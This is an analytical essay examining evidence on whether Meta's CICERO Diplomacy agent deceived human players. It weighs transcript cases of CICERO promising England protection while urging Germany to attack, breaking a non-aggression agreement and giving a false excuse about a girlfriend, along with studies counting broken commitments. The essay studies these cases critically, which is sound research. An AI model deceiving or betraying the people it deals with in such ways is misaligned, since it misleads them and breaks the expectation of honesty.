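Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often CICERO lied or broke a promise in its 40 league games. They reported its scores, how many messages it sent and how many drafts the filters rejected, but the rejection rate is little guide to the honesty of the messages that got through. The evidence on the games comes mostly from critics who read the transcripts and a university group that ran new games and counted the lies and broken promises.

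### The cases against CICERO

Park and colleagues went through the transcripts and reported finding "numerous examples of deception" that the *Science* article did not mention, four of which they describe.

The most serious case comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, which borders England's east coast. It then promised to help England against any such invasion. Once England accepted, CICERO told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought France was supporting him. CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

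Lewis had said that CICERO sometimes changes its mind. That defence works when a player drops a promise after learning something new. Park and colleagues argue that it can't work here, because CICERO planned the attack on England before it offered England protection. On their reading, CICERO made a commitment that it "never intended to keep".

In a human player, that order of events would be close to conclusive evidence of deliberate deception. It is weaker evidence against CICERO, which recalculated its orders after every message. CICERO could have planned to attack England while talking to Germany, switched to defending England while talking to England, and then switched back. Each conversation changed its predictions of what the other players would do, so the conversations could have caused both reversals, although the convenient timing makes this explanation sound contrived.

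There are other possible explanations. CICERO used a separate machine for each conversation, so the machine writing to England may have had a different plan from the one writing to Germany. The promise may have been about a later turn, for which CICERO's intents only imitated what people tend to say. Or the dialogue model may have strayed from a hostile intent and the filters may have missed the mismatch, in which case the message was false when CICERO sent it.

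The remark to Germany about what England believed is harder to excuse. Even if CICERO had sincerely changed its plan, it was using England's outdated belief to encourage an attack on England.

Logs of CICERO's intents could settle what happened if they showed the intent behind each message to England and Germany and the orders CICERO would have submitted at that moment. If the intent behind the promise included no help for England, the promise was false when sent. If the intent included help but the orders already included the attack, the promise was out of date. If both the intent and the orders included help, CICERO really changed its plan twice. The value-based filter's scores would also show whether CICERO had discarded more candid drafts that might have alerted England.

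Meta does not seem to have published such logs. *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to the released code, describes records of CICERO's games that include only conversations with players who consented to their release, and it doesn't mention intents. Bakhtin and colleagues deposited a separate archive of the data for the article's figures and tables. Researchers could run the released models on the recorded positions, but they would get only an estimate of the original intents, because CICERO samples some options at random and the records omit some of the conversations it read.

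The missing logs matter less under Park and colleagues' definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs. They leave out the deceiver's beliefs and intentions because it is hard to say whether an AI system has any. They look instead for regular patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, and most people would call the exchange with England deceptive if a human had conducted it.

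But this definition supports less than Park and colleagues claim. They call the exchange "premeditated deception", which implies that CICERO planned it, and a definition that sets intention aside can't establish that. Calling deception "systematic" also requires some idea of its frequency. Four cases picked from thousands of messages show that CICERO could mislead people, but not how often it did.

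Two of the other cases are easier to explain as changes of mind. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. But it soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

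In both cases the agreement came first, so CICERO may have been sincere at the time. Park and colleagues count these as betrayals because they think an honest commitment must also be kept. That standard is stricter than ordinary usage, where someone who promises in good faith and later backs out has broken their word but hasn't lied. Still, people who back out in good faith usually warn the other person, and Park and colleagues report no warning to either England or Russia.

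CICERO also couldn't have planned to keep either agreement for long, because its intents covered only a few turns. Its explanation to Russia is weak evidence of honesty. It may have been accurate, since the planning module does predict attacks by other players, but it may equally have been what players usually say after betraying an ally.

In the fourth case, CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the *Science* article's lead authors, made the exchange public in 2022. The reply wasn't about a plan and was false when CICERO gave it, so a change of mind can't excuse it. Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie that may have helped CICERO by making the player trust it more.

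They give no evidence that the excuse helped, and nothing in CICERO's design suggests that it chose the excuse for that purpose. The remark falls outside the claim about planned moves, but it contradicts Vice's description of CICERO as "totally honest", and anyone who took "largely honest" in its everyday sense could fairly count it against Meta.

Park and colleagues published a journal version of their paper in *Patterns* on 10 May 2024. Meta responded in a statement to the news agency AFP that CICERO was purely a research project, that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products. The statement addresses the worry that a deceptive system might reach the public, but not whether CICERO had deceived England.

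### Counting broken promises

A month later, researchers at the University of Maryland and three other universities published the first measurements of how often CICERO kept its word, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). They ran 24 new games, with people in 69 of the 168 places and copies of CICERO in the other 99. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a program, unlike the players in Meta's league. CICERO won 20 of the games.

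Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to translate messages into the moves they described, and compared those moves with the orders players submitted. If Germany agreed to move to Sweden and then moved elsewhere, they counted that as a broken commitment. They also asked people to mark each message they received as true or a lie.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Recipient thought it was a lie |
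|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | not applicable |

By this count, CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to one another. This is the best evidence from actual play in CICERO's favour. The count is also a stricter test than checking whether each message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, because it includes sincere promises that CICERO later dropped without telling anyone.

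The numbers are rough, however. In a check on about 4,800 messages, the detector had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71, so only about half of the messages it flagged contained a broken commitment, and it missed 29% of those that did. If the same rates held for CICERO's messages to people, about 27 of the 53 flagged messages would contain a broken commitment and the detector would have missed another 11, for a true rate of about 0.55%. But these are overall figures, and the detector may make different mistakes with CICERO's messages than with people's, which could widen or close the gap between the two.

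The percentages are also out of all messages, including small talk and vague replies that commit the sender to nothing. When the same researchers annotated 8,878 utterances from earlier human games, they found no intended move in half of them. A player can therefore lower its rate by chatting more, and CICERO sent an average of about 205 messages per game, while each person sent about 107.

Counting by relationship avoids this problem. With two to four people in each game, there were between 262 and 282 pairings of a CICERO player with a person, and between 132 and 152 pairings of two people. That is about 0.19 to 0.20 broken commitments per relationship for CICERO and 0.23 to 0.27 for people. CICERO's rate is still lower, but the gap is much smaller than in the rates per message.

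The detector also misses some of the promises that matter most, because it recognises commitments to particular moves but not agreements to form an alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing Turkey, proposes an alliance and a human Italy accepts deceptively. The detector doesn't flag this, and it would equally miss CICERO deceiving a person in the same way. It checks back only as far as the previous message, so it can miss a deal worked out over a long conversation. It also gives a betrayal that ruins someone's game the same weight as a minor breach, such as a fleet ending up in the wrong sea.

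The people in these games marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They could often tell which players were programs, and they got better at it as the game went on, so they may have trusted CICERO less just because they recognized it as a program. They may also have taken its mistakes and contradictions for lies.

Players' suspicions are poor evidence of lying. People marked 45 of their own messages to other people as deliberate lies, and the recipients caught only five of them. If the recipients had made their 162 accusations at random, they would have caught about three. A high rate of suspicion also doesn't show that CICERO misled people, since a player who thinks a message is a lie is unlikely to be deceived by it.

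People also reported lying to CICERO more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues put the rates at 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divided both counts by the total number of messages people sent. Dividing by the number sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller difference but still a large one. CICERO couldn't label its own lies, so the study has no comparable figure for how often it lied.

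The study could have come closer to testing Meta's actual claim by reporting how often CICERO's messages matched its intents. The researchers recorded 2,632 intents, but used them to measure whether other players had persuaded CICERO to change its moves.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are "more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero", and they treat this as a weakness in CICERO's play. Jonathan May, one of the co-authors, was blunter in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an interview with Lee (2024) for the University of Southern California's website. He said that CICERO repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". A broken-commitment rate below 1% doesn't rule this out, so it is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. A message can be irrelevant to CICERO's moves without promising anything, and the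 detector would count it as a message with no broken commitment.

### Did honesty help CICERO win?

Goff's claim that CICERO performs better when it doesn't lie needs its own test, because CICERO could have been honest and won for other reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulations that come close to testing it. In each pairing, one version of CICERO played 280 games against six copies of another program. The opponents were either imitation agents, which copy how people talk and move but don't plan, or copies of CICERO. With seven players, an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

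| Version | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| The same, without intents or filters | 52.0% | not tested |
| CICERO, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |

Removing the controls meant to keep CICERO honest did not lower its score in any of these comparisons, nor did it clearly raise it. The largest difference, 3.5 percentage points, is modest given margins of error of nearly two points on each score. Sending more messages affected the score far more than controlling their content did.

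Bakhtin and colleagues warn against relying on these results. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, and the imitation agents had learned this pattern without learning what causes it. A program could get better treatment from them by sending many messages, whatever the messages said. Removing the filters also let more messages through, which would have raised the score by itself. The copies of CICERO were much harder to influence through messages, but they also differed from human players. They estimated the value of a position without looking at the conversations, so they had little basis for punishing a player who lied.

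The simulations don't isolate the effect of honesty. The version without intents also lacked the filters for nonsense and strategic mistakes, and it wasn't designed to lie. It wrote whatever a person might have written, which would often have been true.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 180 games that CICERO played against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent CICERO's normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages taken from old human games. The best option gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with an uncertainty range from 0.5 fewer to 0.9 more. Playing France rather than Russia gained 2.8 more. If CICERO won these games because of its truthful messages, replacing them with random ones should have made a bigger difference.

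People might respond to honesty in ways that programs don't, but the human games also offer little support for Goff. When CICERO suggested a move to a person who had been planning something else, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when people made such suggestions to one another. A player who had earned unusual trust through honesty should have done better, although these players knew they might be talking to a program.

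Meta's league offers a little more support for the value of conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often CICERO and another player coordinated a supported move, with one giving the support and the other making the move. CICERO's final orders produced 2.6 of these per game, while the orders it would have given before each turn's conversation would have produced 2.1. Talking therefore seems to have helped CICERO cooperate, and cooperation depends on players doing at least some of what they say. But the human players averaged 3.5, so exceptional cooperation can't explain CICERO's success.

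CICERO's strategy is a more likely explanation for its success. In a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's post on CICERO, one of the *Science* article's authors wrote that expert players generally considered its strategy and tactics extremely strong but saw room for improvement in its dialogue. A commenter on *Human-level full-press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post about the launch, suggested instead that CICERO won by proposing plans that benefited both sides and then mostly following through. Both could be true, because a player with a good strategy can offer better plans and may have less need to lie.

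To test Goff's claim properly, researchers would have to enter two versions of CICERO in games against people, with the same planning module and the same number of messages, and allow only one of them to misstate its plans.
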